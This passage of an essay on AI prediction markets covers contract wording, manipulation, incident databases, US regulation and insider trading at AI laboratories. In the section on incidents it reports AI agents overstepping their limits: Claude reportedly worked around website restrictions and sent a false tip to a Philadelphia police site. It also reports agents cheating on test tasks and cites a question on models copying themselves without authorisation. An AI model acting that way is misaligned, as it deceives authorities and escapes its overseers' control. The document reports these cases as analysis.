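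| The model has a certain name | A few people at the company | The same people |
| Company A tops a leaderboard at noon | Company A, by entering a version that voters prefer | A rival that does the same |
| At least one of five laboratories passes a test | Any one of them, if its model can | Only all five together |
| All five pass | Only all five together | Any one of them |
| Somebody posts a computer-checked proof of a stated theorem | Anyone who has a proof | Nobody, unless one group has the only proof and holds it back |
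| Employment in an occupation falls below a figure | Practically nobody | Practically nobody |

Holding back a result is the easiest kind of interference because it leaves no trace. A laboratory that finds a proof on 20 December can publish it on 2 January, and a contract with a year-end deadline pays nothing. Competition limits this, since another group might publish first.

The table also shows a drawback of the earlier advice to list one contract per laboratory. Separate contracts help to pool private information, but a single company controls the outcome of each. A joint contract on "at least one of five" laboratories is much harder to block, but pools insiders' knowledge less reliably. An exchange can list both kinds, put tight position limits on the separate contracts, and present the joint price as the headline figure. Traders can then use what they learn from the separate prices when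 they trade the joint contract.

### Defences

Averaging over time makes it harder to manipulate a contract by targeting a single moment. Polymarket's June contract on the best AI model settled on the Arena ranking at noon on the 30th, so a company could time a new version for that minute. The contract could instead have paid each company's backers according to the share of days in June that the company led. If a company took the lead on 29 June and kept it, its backers would then have received about 7 cents per share instead of $1. The drawback is that they would have received the same 7 cents if the company had taken the lead that day with a much better model.

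Averaging is less reliable when a contract settles on a market price, as Kalshi's rules allow when the exchange cannot determine an outcome. It protects only markets where other traders already correct the price. In the earlier example, if other traders corrected the price every day, holding it at 50 cents for a week would cost the investor about $5,761 in expected losses, seven times the cost of a single push. But on Manifold, most of the effect of a single push remained a week later, so a weekly average would have kept more than three quarters of the distortion at no extra cost to the manipulator.

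Using several sources makes the outcome harder to manipulate if the sources are independent. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of getting to the top of any one benchmark by some trick. If the contract requires first place on at least two of three benchmarks, the chance falls to about 10%. If the same trick works on all three, because voters and automated graders both like long, confident answers, the chance stays at 20%. Every added source also makes it more likely that one of them won't test the model before the deadline, which widens the measurement gap. For a release date, extra sources can confirm the launch but don't affect its timing.

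Position limits make interference less rewarding, but they restrict honest traders as well. With an $850 limit, the investor would need four people, or four accounts, to push the price from 30 to 50 cents. Pushing it back would take seven, because "no" contracts cost more than the "yes" contracts she bought. An employee who controls a launch can hold the maximum on every date of a ladder, and on two exchanges. To cap her gain, the limit has to cover all contracts that depend on the same decision.

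The remaining option is to bar the people who decide the outcome from trading. Kalshi already bars employees of a contract's resolution source. If Polymarket applied the same rule to its Astra contract, whose main source is OpenAI, it would exclude the company's whole staff, most of whom have no say over the launch but some of whom know a good deal about it. A narrower rule would bar only the people whose approval each contract's event needs. An exchange can't know who they are, so the laboratory would have to supply the names, update the list as a launch approaches, and accept that it includes its own chief executive. Even then, a decision-maker could trade through a friend's account. So for contracts that one company controls, it seems wise to combine the ban with a position limit low enough to make that not worth the trouble.

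## Contracts on AI incidents

A laboratory can tell an exchange which of its staff approve a launch, but nobody can list everyone who could cause, stage or conceal an AI accident. Contracts on accidents, misuse and misbehaviour also have to pay on what people report, because an incident, unlike a release, can happen without anybody noticing.

### What the sources count

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects public reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Each incident counts equally, whether it is a fatal crash or an embarrassing chatbot reply.

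The OECD's incident monitor uses software to scan news articles for AI incidents and for "hazards", events that could have led to harm, and to group articles that seem to describe the same event. Its total therefore depends on what journalists cover and how the software sorts their articles.

Legally required reports depend less on news coverage, but they include only incidents that meet the legal definition. Under a California law signed in 2025, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's emergency office about "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control qualifies if it causes death or injury. The reports are confidential and the law provides only for anonymised yearly summaries, so a contract could use little more than a total, which will often be zero. The American road-safety regulator does publish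 crash reports for automated vehicles, which manufacturers have had to file since 2021. It relaxed the reporting rules in 2025, so a fall in reported crashes since then may be partly due to the rule change.

Test results avoid the reporting problem because nobody has to be harmed or admit to an incident. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 fixed scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker doesn't measure how much damage the same behaviour does in use.

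### When reporting doubles

Suppose AI causes 400 harmful incidents a year and a database records a quarter of them, or 100. A contract pays $1 if the database records more than 150 next year. AI again causes 400 incidents that year, but a new law and a larger team of editors raise the recorded share to half. The database records 200, so the contract pays out even though AI caused no more incidents than before.

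The price would also have been misleading. If neither harm nor reporting changed, chance alone would move the total by only about 10 either way, so "yes" would be nearly worthless. If traders saw a 30% chance that reporting would double and no chance that harm would rise, they would price the contract at about 30 cents. A newspaper might well describe that as a 30% chance of a surge in AI harm. The database's editors would have the best private information, because they know their own budget and backlog.

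A method ecologists use to count fish might help estimate the total number of AI incidents, including those missing from every database. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The first database contains half of the second one's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were about 200. Now suppose the first database grows to 160 entries because its staff search more thoroughly. It should then share about 64 with the second, and the estimate is still 160 × 80 / 64 = 200. A contract on this estimate would be much less sensitive to reporting than a contract on either database's total.

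The method assumes that the two databases find incidents independently. Both rely heavily on the news, so they tend to catch the same well-publicised cases and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate would rise if people used AI more, even if each use were no more dangerous. A contract on the danger of each use would need to divide the estimate by some measure of use, which companies mostly do not publish.

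### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which the site marked as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

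A contract on whether an AI system would send false information to the police by the end of July should have resolved "yes". An exchange that settled it in early August would have paid the "no" side, because there was no public evidence of a false tip. Insiders could not have corrected the price either, because nobody had noticed the false tip yet.

The simplest fix is to set separate deadlines for the event and the evidence. The contract would cover incidents up to 31 July but settle six months later. If half of the incidents still hidden came to light every two months, a two-month wait would catch 50% of them, six months 88% and a year 98%. For traders who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a six-month wait adds about 2.4 cents to the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct, which seems acceptable for catching most of the incidents.

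A contract could instead pay if the company discloses an incident by a certain date, but then the company would control the outcome, as with a declaration of AGI.

Severity would have been another source of dispute. Anthropic called the impact of the incidents minimal, while the police clearly considered the delay serious. To settle a contract on "a serious AI incident", the exchange would have had to choose between these views. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so traders estimating the chance of a repeat would have to guess how long the suspension will last as well as how the models will behave.

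### Choosing the wording

| Contract pays if | What the price mostly reflects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Incident Database lists any incident this month | Almost nothing, since it listed more than four a week in 2024 | The price stays near $1 |
| The database lists more than 150 incidents next year | Reporting, use of AI and harm, mixed together | A change of editors can decide it |
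| One incident causes over $1 billion of damage | The risk of a rare disaster | People will argue about the cause and the sum |
| The best model cheats in fewer than 1% of runs on a fixed test | Training methods and chance | A company can train for the test |

Questions about damage above a large sum are least affected by under-reporting, since few companies can hide a billion-dollar loss for long. In 2021, Metaculus asked whether an AI malfunction would precipitate an event causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage by 2032. The word "malfunction" excludes crimes committed with AI tools that worked correctly. The word "precipitated" leaves much to the judgment of whoever resolves the question, because a power cut that begins with an AI error may become a disaster only because an operator ignored the alarms. The threshold is also so high that forecasters may get no feedback for years.

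Another set of Metaculus questions covers which cause, such as AI, would be to blame if a catastrophe killed at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. These questions have the same difficulties as the extinction contract, except that some people would survive to resolve them.

The 2023 list of *AI safety forecasting questions* includes a more specific incident, whether the first model trained with at least ten times GPT-4's computing power would send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The list marks this question as hard or impossible to settle and gives two ways to ask it. Forecasters could assume a future with a typical amount of safety work and regulation, or they could average over every future they think possible. Assuming a typical future makes forecasting easier, but each forecaster imagines a different one. A tradable contract averages over possible futures automatically,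 because it pays out based on what actually happens. Its price therefore also reflects futures in which laboratories became alarmed and took more care, so a low price might mean that traders think the models are harmless or that they expect them to be well guarded.

A rate on a fixed test makes the clearest contract, but if the threshold is close to the current score, the outcome depends largely on chance. In 1,000 runs, a model with a true cheating rate of 0.8% has more than a one in four chance of cheating at least ten times and so missing a target of "below 1%". The rules should fix the number of runs and the version of the scenarios, and a threshold of 2% would be safer.

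### Paying people to cause harm

The best-known objection to contracts on harmful events is that they reward people for causing them. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political, economic and military developments in eight Middle Eastern countries. The project's website included sample contracts on events such as the assassination of Yasser Arafat. Two senators denounced the project on 28 July as a market in terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Robin Hanson, one of the market's designers, has pointed out that traders could have staked only tens of dollars, too little to make an attack profitable.

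However, the incentive to profit by causing harm is real. In April 2017 a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would gain value if the club's shares fell. He used an ordinary stock market, where the same incentive exists every day and on a much larger scale than in prediction markets.

Suppose a contract on a serious AI-enabled cyberattack trades at 2 cents under Hanson's rule with *b* = $10,000. An attacker who buys until the price reaches 90 cents pays $22,824 and makes a profit of $38,067 if the attack happens. Colonial Pipeline paid its attackers about $4.4 million in 2021, so the contract would add little to what someone able to do that much damage could earn.

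An attacker could profit from such a market with trades that hardly anyone would notice. Buying until the price rises from 2 to 4 cents costs $206 and earns $6,931 if the attack happens. Defenders of these markets also argue that the attacker's own trades would raise the alarm, but that argument applies to large price changes, such as a jump from 2 to 90 cents.

Trivial incidents are the greater worry. Suppose a contract on "an AI system sends false information to a public authority" trades at 20 cents. Buying up to 90 cents costs $20,794 and would make a profit of $15,041 if the incident happened, and an AI agent with a web browser could probably cause it in an afternoon. A contract on the number of incidents is just as vulnerable when the count is near the threshold, because one more submission to the database may decide it. A tight position limit would reduce the reward, and Tupikova (2026)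 reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that American exchanges must collect data on traders' identities under rules that apply from 29 January 2027. But it seems better not to list contracts that are this easy to manipulate.

Traders can also pressure whoever reports the harm. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a journalist at The Times of Israel, wrote that Polymarket gamblers had threatened to kill him unless he changed a report about an Iranian missile. Editors of an incident database, or the staff of a small testing company, could face similar threats if enough money depended on one entry.

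So far AI contracts have been too small for much of this, at about $25 million in all by Asterisk's count. The Office of Rep. Levin (2026) put the money wagered on the timing of American strikes on Iran alone at over half a billion dollars, more than 20 times as much. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a Polymarket trader who bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before American forces captured him in January, and made more than $400,000. If AI incidents ever attracted sums like these, a would-be attacker would have much more to gain.

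### The American rules

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates federally licensed exchanges such as Kalshi, approved a rule on 4 December 2026 for contracts on sensitive subjects. The law names five such subjects: terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and conduct that is unlawful under federal or state law. In 2024 the agency proposed banning contracts on all of them, but the new rule has no automatic ban. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), the agency asks whether a contract "involves" one of these activities and, if so, whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

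A contract involves an activity only if an event within the activity, or the activity's extent, determines how the contract settles. In an example from the agency's June proposal, quoted in The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, a contract on whether Islamic State kills more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, but one on whether airports improve their screening does not. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* reports that the agency thought contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war "highly likely" to fail the public-interest test.

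CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that under the final rule, the CFTC must start any review within 10 days of a contract's listing and can take up to 90 days. The agency weighs benefits such as insurance and better prices against the risks of manipulation and inside information. Under the June text (Federal Register, 2026), staff would send the exchange their concerns by day 15, the exchange could answer by day 30, and the contract would stay listed if the agency had issued no order by day 90. The agency could ask the exchange to suspend trading during the review but could not force it to. A 60-day contract could therefore settle before the agency reached a decision.

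On a longer contract, the CFTC could end trading and have the exchange close out everyone's positions. A trader with good information would then lose the payout she had bought, and she should allow for that risk from the start. Shaw (2026), in the Lawfare article *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, had argued in September that the agency was misreading its statute and creating needless red tape for itself.

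Congress may go further on death and war. The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote on 19 November 2026, and the House has yet to vote. According to Project Euthyna's *Senate passes DEATH BETS Act* (2026), the bill would ban two kinds of contract on federally regulated exchanges. The first is contracts that expressly refer to terrorism, assassination, war or American military operations. The second is contracts that, when listed, people can reasonably expect to settle mainly on an individual's death. The original text by the bill's sponsor, Adam Schiff, in the U.S. Senate's *DEATH BETS Act* (2026), also included anything that someone could construe as "correlating closely" to a death. That might have covered a contract on billion-dollar accidents, which often kill people.

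Here is how some AI contracts would probably fare, on a plain reading of the two texts:

| Contract | CFTC rule | Senate bill, if it becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| A model's cheating rate on a fixed test | Outside it | Allowed |
| An AI-enabled theft of more than $100 million | Involves a crime, so the agency may review it | Allowed |
| Terrorists use AI in an attack that kills ten people | Very likely to fail | Banned |
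| A driverless car kills a pedestrian this year | Outside it, unless a crime decides the outcome | Banned |
| A database lists more than 300 AI incidents | Unclear, since some entries are crimes | Probably allowed |
| AI causes human extinction by 2031 | Probably outside it | Probably banned |

The CFTC's rule poses the greatest risk to contracts on misuse, because misuse is often a crime. The rule's application to accidents and misbehaviour is less clear. A person who knowingly files a false police tip may be breaking the law, but it is hard to say whether anyone acted unlawfully when Claude sent its tip.

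An exchange that tries to avoid the subject of death can leave a gap in what its contracts measure. Kalshi's contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office excluded death. After he was killed, Kalshi declined to pay those who had bet on his leaving, as Grigera Naón recounts. A contract on serious AI accidents that left out fatal ones would cover near misses but not the worst cases.

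### Insurance prices

Insurers already price some of these risks, and they handle two of the problems above better than an exchange can. A buyer of insurance must normally stand to lose from the event, which removes most of the profit from causing it. Britain made this a legal requirement for life insurance in 1774, when people were gambling by taking out policies on strangers' lives. A company must also answer an insurer's questions truthfully or risk losing its cover. Its engineers may not be allowed to trade on a security weakness, but the company can disclose it to the insurer in confidence.

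It is hard to work out the probability of an AI incident from an insurance premium. Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for $10 million of cover against harm done by its AI agents, and the insurer expects to spend 60% of that premium, or $120,000, on claims. The implied chance of a claim is 1.2% a year if a typical claim is for the full $10 million, but 6% if it is for $2 million. Insurers rarely publish the share of premiums they expect to spend on claims or the size of a typical claim. They also cap their payouts and can exclude AI altogether, so premiums are little help in estimating the risk of the catastrophes that people most want to forecast.

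Catastrophe bonds come closer to a public price. Investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and they earn extra interest in return. The insurer Beazley sold a $45 million bond covering cyberattacks in January 2023, and other insurers followed that year. If such a bond pays 8 percentage points a year above the safe rate and investors have a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, reading the 8 points as a probability overstates the risk fourfold. Investors demand the other 6 points for bearing a rare loss that nobody can estimate well. A rise from 8 to 12 points could still be a useful warning, though it might only mean that investors have less money to spare.

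A cyber bond also avoids disputes over cause, because it pays according to the size of the loss whether or not the attackers used AI. Anyone who wants to know AI's share of that risk has to estimate it separately. For large losses, a cyber bond still seems better than a contract whose settlement depends on proving what an AI did, and enough money is at stake to make the separate estimate worthwhile for an insurer.

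## Insiders at AI laboratories

An insurer can ask a laboratory what its engineers know before setting a premium, but an exchange gets that information only when the engineers trade, which their employers usually forbid. Some people apparently trade anyway, though the evidence varies in strength, from a company's admission to guesses about anonymous accounts.

### One dismissal and 77 suspicious positions

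In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee over activity on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of the story. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". A spokesperson said company policy forbids this. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't tell which contracts the employee bought or whether the trades made any price more accurate.

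The other evidence about OpenAI comes from trading patterns. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, which shows the account (or "wallet") behind each trade but not its owner. The financial data firm Unusual Whales searched these records for new wallets with little trading history and large stakes. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets around OpenAI events since March 2023, including the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no previous trades staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made more than $16,000, and the wallet made no further trades.

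The blockchain records the sums and times of the bets, but it doesn't prove that the wallets' owners worked at OpenAI, or even that the 13 wallets had 13 owners. Some of the bets also have innocent explanations. Newspapers were already reporting talks about Altman's return when the wallet's owner placed the bet, and Reuters had reported in July 2025 that OpenAI would soon release a browser, though not on which day.

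A search for new accounts with large bets will also find newcomers who guessed correctly. Suppose 2% of the new wallets that bet on a launch belong to insiders, who always choose the right side, and the rest choose it 30% of the time. Then only about 6% of the winning new wallets belong to insiders. A cluster of 13 is much stronger evidence than a single win, but its strength depends on how many new wallets backed the wrong date in the same 40 hours, and the cluster would mean little if just as many did.

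### The Google engineer

In late 2025, people watching Polymarket noticed that an account called AlphaRaccoon kept winning bets on Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of top trending searches. On 27 May 2026, prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. According to the Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the account was his. Prosecutors allege that he looked up the results in an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", risked $2,754,092 between 15 October and 4 December 2025, and made about $1.2 million.

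No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors published them. The engineer's lawyers, who asked the court in September to dismiss the case, argue mainly that American law doesn't cover the bets. He does not outright deny profiting from internal information, according to WIRED's account in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

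Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, a Google employee bet on the singer d4vd as the year's most-searched person when the market put the chance near zero. The contracts were not about AI models, but a laboratory engineer who has seen an unreleased benchmark score is in much the same position. The bet also supports letting such people trade, because the public price was badly wrong and someone at Google had better information.

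According to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026), the government alleges that he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, and switched to d4vd after Google's internal data changed. His early trades would therefore have pushed the price towards the wrong answer. Trades by laboratory staff can do the same when plans are provisional. Anyone at OpenAI who relied on the schedule in early September and bought "yes" on an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have lost when the model failed its safety tests.

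People outside a company can also learn secrets that would move a market's price. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a case at an accounting firm. An AI laboratory's outside evaluators, lawyers and hardware suppliers are in a similar position to an auditor, since their work requires access to such secrets.

### Why some people want insiders to trade

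Robin Hanson has long argued that insiders should be allowed to trade because prices then become accurate sooner. In 1966, the law professor Henry Manne made a similar argument about shares. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, took the same view in 2025. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes him praising the site because it "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market".

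This argument is stronger for AI than for search rankings. Anthropic had a private estimate of its research speed-up in August, but the public learned the probable size of the speed-up only when METR reported in November. If staff could have traded on a contract about METR's estimate, the price might have risen up to three months earlier, and governments and other companies could have used that time.

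Rivals also learn less from a market price than from a leaked document. If a contract on an October launch rises from 40 to 95 cents, they learn that the launch will probably happen, but nothing about how the model works. A yes-or-no contract would likewise have revealed very little of the detail that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Sometimes, though, the yes-or-no answer is itself the secret. A contract on whether a laboratory will report a serious weakness in widely used software by Friday would prompt attackers to act quickly. A rival that knows a laboratory's launch date can schedule its own launch earlier.

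Employees also receive confidential information on the understanding that they will use it for work. If they could trade on it, laboratories would probably share test results with fewer of their own people. That would be a serious harm even if forecasts improved, because safety staff need to know about bad results. Someone waiting to trade on a problem also has a reason to hide it from colleagues, and people who control a launch could bet on a delay and then cause one.

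Insiders can also discourage outsiders' research, as Fishman and Hagerty (1992) argued in *Insider Trading and the Efficiency of Stock Prices*. An analyst who might spend $1,000 testing a model will not bother if a laboratory employee who already knows the score can trade first. Losing the analyst's research does little harm when the score is due next week, because the employee's information is better. It could do more harm on a question about 2035, since no employee knows the answer.

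### What insiders cost everybody else

Market makers offer worse prices when they fear they are trading with insiders. Glosten and Milgrom (1985) worked out how much worse the prices get in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market with Heterogeneously Informed Traders*.

In their model, a dealer posts one price at which she will buy a contract and another at which she will sell it. Competition from other dealers keeps her average profit at zero. She can't tell whether each arriving trader is an insider or an ordinary trader. In the simplest version, insiders know the outcome for certain, and ordinary traders buy or sell with equal probability for reasons of their own.

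Suppose the event has a 50% chance and 10 of every 100 traders are insiders:

1. If the event will happen, all 10 insiders buy, and so do 45 of the 90 ordinary traders, which makes 55 buyers.
2. If it won't happen, the insiders sell, and only the 45 ordinary traders buy.
3. Both cases were equally likely beforehand, so after someone buys, the chance of the event is 55/(55 + 45), or 55%.
4. The dealer must therefore charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, she can pay only 45 cents when someone sells to her.

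With 40 insiders in every 100 traders, there are 70 buyers if the event will happen and 30 if it won't, so the dealer sells at 70 cents and buys at 30. If *m* is the share of insiders, the dealer sells at (1 + *m*)/2 dollars and buys at (1 − *m*)/2.

Ordinary traders pay for the insiders' profits. With 10 insiders and 90 ordinary traders, each insider makes 45 cents and each ordinary trader loses 5 cents on average, for a total of $4.50 on each side. With 40 insiders, the average ordinary trader loses 20 cents.

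The same model shows how much faster prices improve. After each purchase, the dealer multiplies the odds of the event by (1 + *m*)/(1 − *m*), and after each sale she divides them by the same number. The last column of the table gives the average number of trades before her estimate passes 95%, if the event is going to happen.

| Share of insiders | Dealer buys at | Dealer sells at | Average loss per ordinary trade at these prices | Trades needed to pass 95% |
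|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 cents | 50.5 cents | 0.5 cents | 14,800 |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents | 150 |
| 20% | 40 cents | 60 cents | 10 cents | 40 |
| 40% | 30 cents | 70 cents | 20 cents | 10 |

Hanson's claim holds up well here. A contract with a few trades a day would take years to reach the right answer with 1% insiders, but would take a few days with 40%.

Ordinary traders may leave rather than keep losing money to insiders. If 75 of the 90 ordinary traders leave because a 5-cent loss per trade is too much, the 10 insiders make up 40% of the remaining 25 traders. The dealer then has to quote 30 and 70 cents even though no new insider has arrived, and the remaining ordinary traders lose 20 cents per trade. More of them may then leave, until the insiders have nobody to trade with.

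Wide quotes also exclude people with partial knowledge. A researcher whose evidence suggests a 65% chance would buy at 55 cents but not at 70. Most private knowledge about AI is partial, so a few people who know a launch date for certain can keep out many people with useful hints. An automatic market maker with a sponsor doesn't have to widen its quotes, because the sponsor bears the loss.

Real dealers don't know what share of traders are insiders, so they guess from the contract's subject. A contract about one company's product probably has more insiders than a contract on employment. Suspicion alone makes a dealer widen her quotes, so a credible ban can help a market even if few insiders ever wanted to trade.

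### American law on trading with secrets

The main American rule is Rule 180.1, which the CFTC adopted in 2011. It prohibits fraud in connection with futures, commodities and swaps, a broad category of financial contracts that the agency says includes event contracts. A trader breaks the rule by deceiving somebody, typically an employer who gave her information in confidence. The rule does not prohibit trading on superior information as such, and oil companies and grain merchants have long used futures to act on private knowledge of their own business.

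A laboratory would probably not break Rule 180.1 just by trading on its own plans, though it might break an exchange's rules. Employees who traded with their employer's informed permission would also have a good defence, because they would not be deceiving anyone.

The government first applied these provisions to a prediction market on 23 April 2026. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), prosecutors and the CFTC accused a soldier, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, of using classified information to win more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on Nicolás Maduro's removal from power. They also charged him under the "Eddie Murphy rule", which bars trading on confidential government information and is named after the star of the film *Trading Places*. The same rule could apply to American officials who test unreleased AI models.

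Both defendants say their contracts were bets, not swaps. Van Dyke's lawyers announced a motion making this argument in July, according to Breen's *CFTC’s First Event-Contract Insider Trading Lawsuit Challenged*. American law counts a contract on an event as a swap if the event has a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Sidley's lawyers think this will be harder to show for Google's search rankings than for Maduro's removal, which could have affected oil prices. A leading laboratory's decision to launch or cancel a model can move share prices, so contracts on AI releases would probably be easier to classify as swaps than Spagnuolo's contracts. Contracts on a medal at a mathematics competition look harder to classify that way.

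Prosecutors can avoid the argument about swaps by charging wire fraud, which covers any scheme to obtain money or property by deception. But Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) points out that confidential information counts as property only if it has commercial value to the company that holds it. In July 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea, who had bought artworks just before the site featured them on its home page. The court found insufficient evidence that the choice of artworks was valuable to OpenSea's business.

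An unreleased model's scores would probably count as the laboratory's property, since the laboratory keeps them from competitors and plans its launches around them. An employee's general sense that progress is speeding up would be much harder to treat as property. A researcher who buys "AGI before 2035" because this year's work went surprisingly well may be breaking her employer's policy, but it would be difficult to identify a specific secret she used.

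According to Law360, the government alleges that Spagnuolo used Polymarket's international platform, which Americans may not use, and that a team based mainly in New York chooses the platform's contracts. His lawyers say the United States has no authority over an Italian citizen betting from Zurich on a foreign site. If the court agrees, laboratory staff outside the United States will face much less legal risk there.

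### How exchanges look for insiders

Kalshi prohibits insider trading. In February 2026 it banned two people, a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and a former candidate for governor of California, according to Gizmodo. Around June it said it would check where customers work before letting them trade contracts with a high risk of insider trading. In October it examined a few small bets on the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026). Even small bets can draw scrutiny, which matters for AI contracts because their stakes are usually small.

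The CFTC approved a broader rule on 23 November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, lists what exchanges must collect on every trader:

- name and physical address
- email address and phone number
- occupation and employer
- anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it

Exchanges must send these files to the agency every day by 9 a.m. The first parts of the rule apply from 29 January 2027, but exchanges have twelve months from publication, until about the end of November 2027, to start sending the identity files.

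Until now, exchanges had to give the CFTC identifying data only if they happened to keep it. That worked when most customers traded through brokers, who filed their own reports, but many people now trade directly. Breen's *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders* reports that the agency, in proposing the rule, called the information "necessary to detect insider trading and prevent wash trading". The CFTC also wants to follow traders across exchanges that list similar contracts, which would make it easier to find an engineer who splits her purchases between two exchanges to stay below each one's position limit.

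The identity files matter more for AI markets than the older reports on large traders. According to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, the June proposal set the threshold for those reports at 125,000 contracts. The employee in the earlier example who could earn $20,000 by delaying a launch held only 20,000 contracts, well below that threshold.

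With employer data, an exchange can identify an OpenAI engineer who trades on OpenAI's launches in her own name, but not a brother who trades on her information. It can identify a consultant only if someone knows that the consultant's firm works for the laboratory. The rule also covers only federally licensed exchanges, so it would not have applied to the platform that Spagnuolo allegedly used.

Other traders can learn more from Polymarket's blockchain than they will from the new American data. In *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026), Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing. Under the new rule, exchanges must publish the time, price and size of each trade, but the public will not see who traded. Someone watching a licensed exchange will see heavy buying before a launch without knowing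 whether it came from 13 new accounts or one old customer. Regulators will find insiders more easily, but ordinary traders will learn less from insiders' trades.

### Markets inside companies

A company can let its staff bet company money on its own questions. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied this practice at Google, Ford, and a basic materials producer they call Firm X.

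The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of company experts at all three firms, by as much as 25% in mean squared error, even though few people traded, the rewards were small, and some traders had a stake in the projects they were betting on. A 25% reduction in mean squared error cuts the typical error by about 13%, a useful but modest gain.

Prices in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about Google. The bias shrank over time, and experienced and successful traders bet against it. In an earlier paper, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2009) found that Google employees who sat near each other tended to trade alike. Coworkers share what they know when they talk, so twenty people from one corridor may hold only a few independent opinions.

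Google, which also develops some of the leading AI models, opened another internal market, Gleangen, in 2020. Anthropic's staff answer informal polls about how much AI speeds up their work, but they lose nothing by exaggerating. A contract on what METR would conclude, with prizes for accuracy, would have rewarded people for discounting their colleagues' enthusiasm.

An internal market avoids most of the legal problems because the employer consents and no outside trader loses money. Ordinary laboratory staff, whom an exchange would exclude, could supply the scattered judgements about training runs, test results and schedules that Hayek had in mind. The company still has to bar people from betting on decisions they control. It also has to hide individual bets from managers, since few people will openly bet against their boss's deadline.

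The public learns nothing from an internal market unless the laboratory publishes the prices. If the laboratory can choose which prices to publish, it will be tempted to publish the flattering ones. It could avoid this by announcing the list of questions and the publication dates in advance, and by giving an outside evaluator the full record. Readers could then check past prices against outcomes. If events that staff had priced at 80 cents happened only 65% of the time, readers could adjust for the optimism.

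### Five ways to handle what insiders know

| Design | When the public learns | Who pays | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on insiders | When the company announces | Readers, who have to wait | Launch dates, names and other decisions of one company |
| Trading with later disclosure | Soon after the trade | Ordinary traders and dealers | Contracts whose sponsor covers the losses |
| Trading after a fixed delay | About a month later, for example | Ordinary traders, but less | Capability and timeline questions running for years |
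| Internal market with published prices | On dates set in advance | The company, through prizes and lost secrecy | Judgements scattered among many staff |
| Required disclosure by the company | On dates set by law | The company, through lost secrecy | Definite figures, such as test scores |

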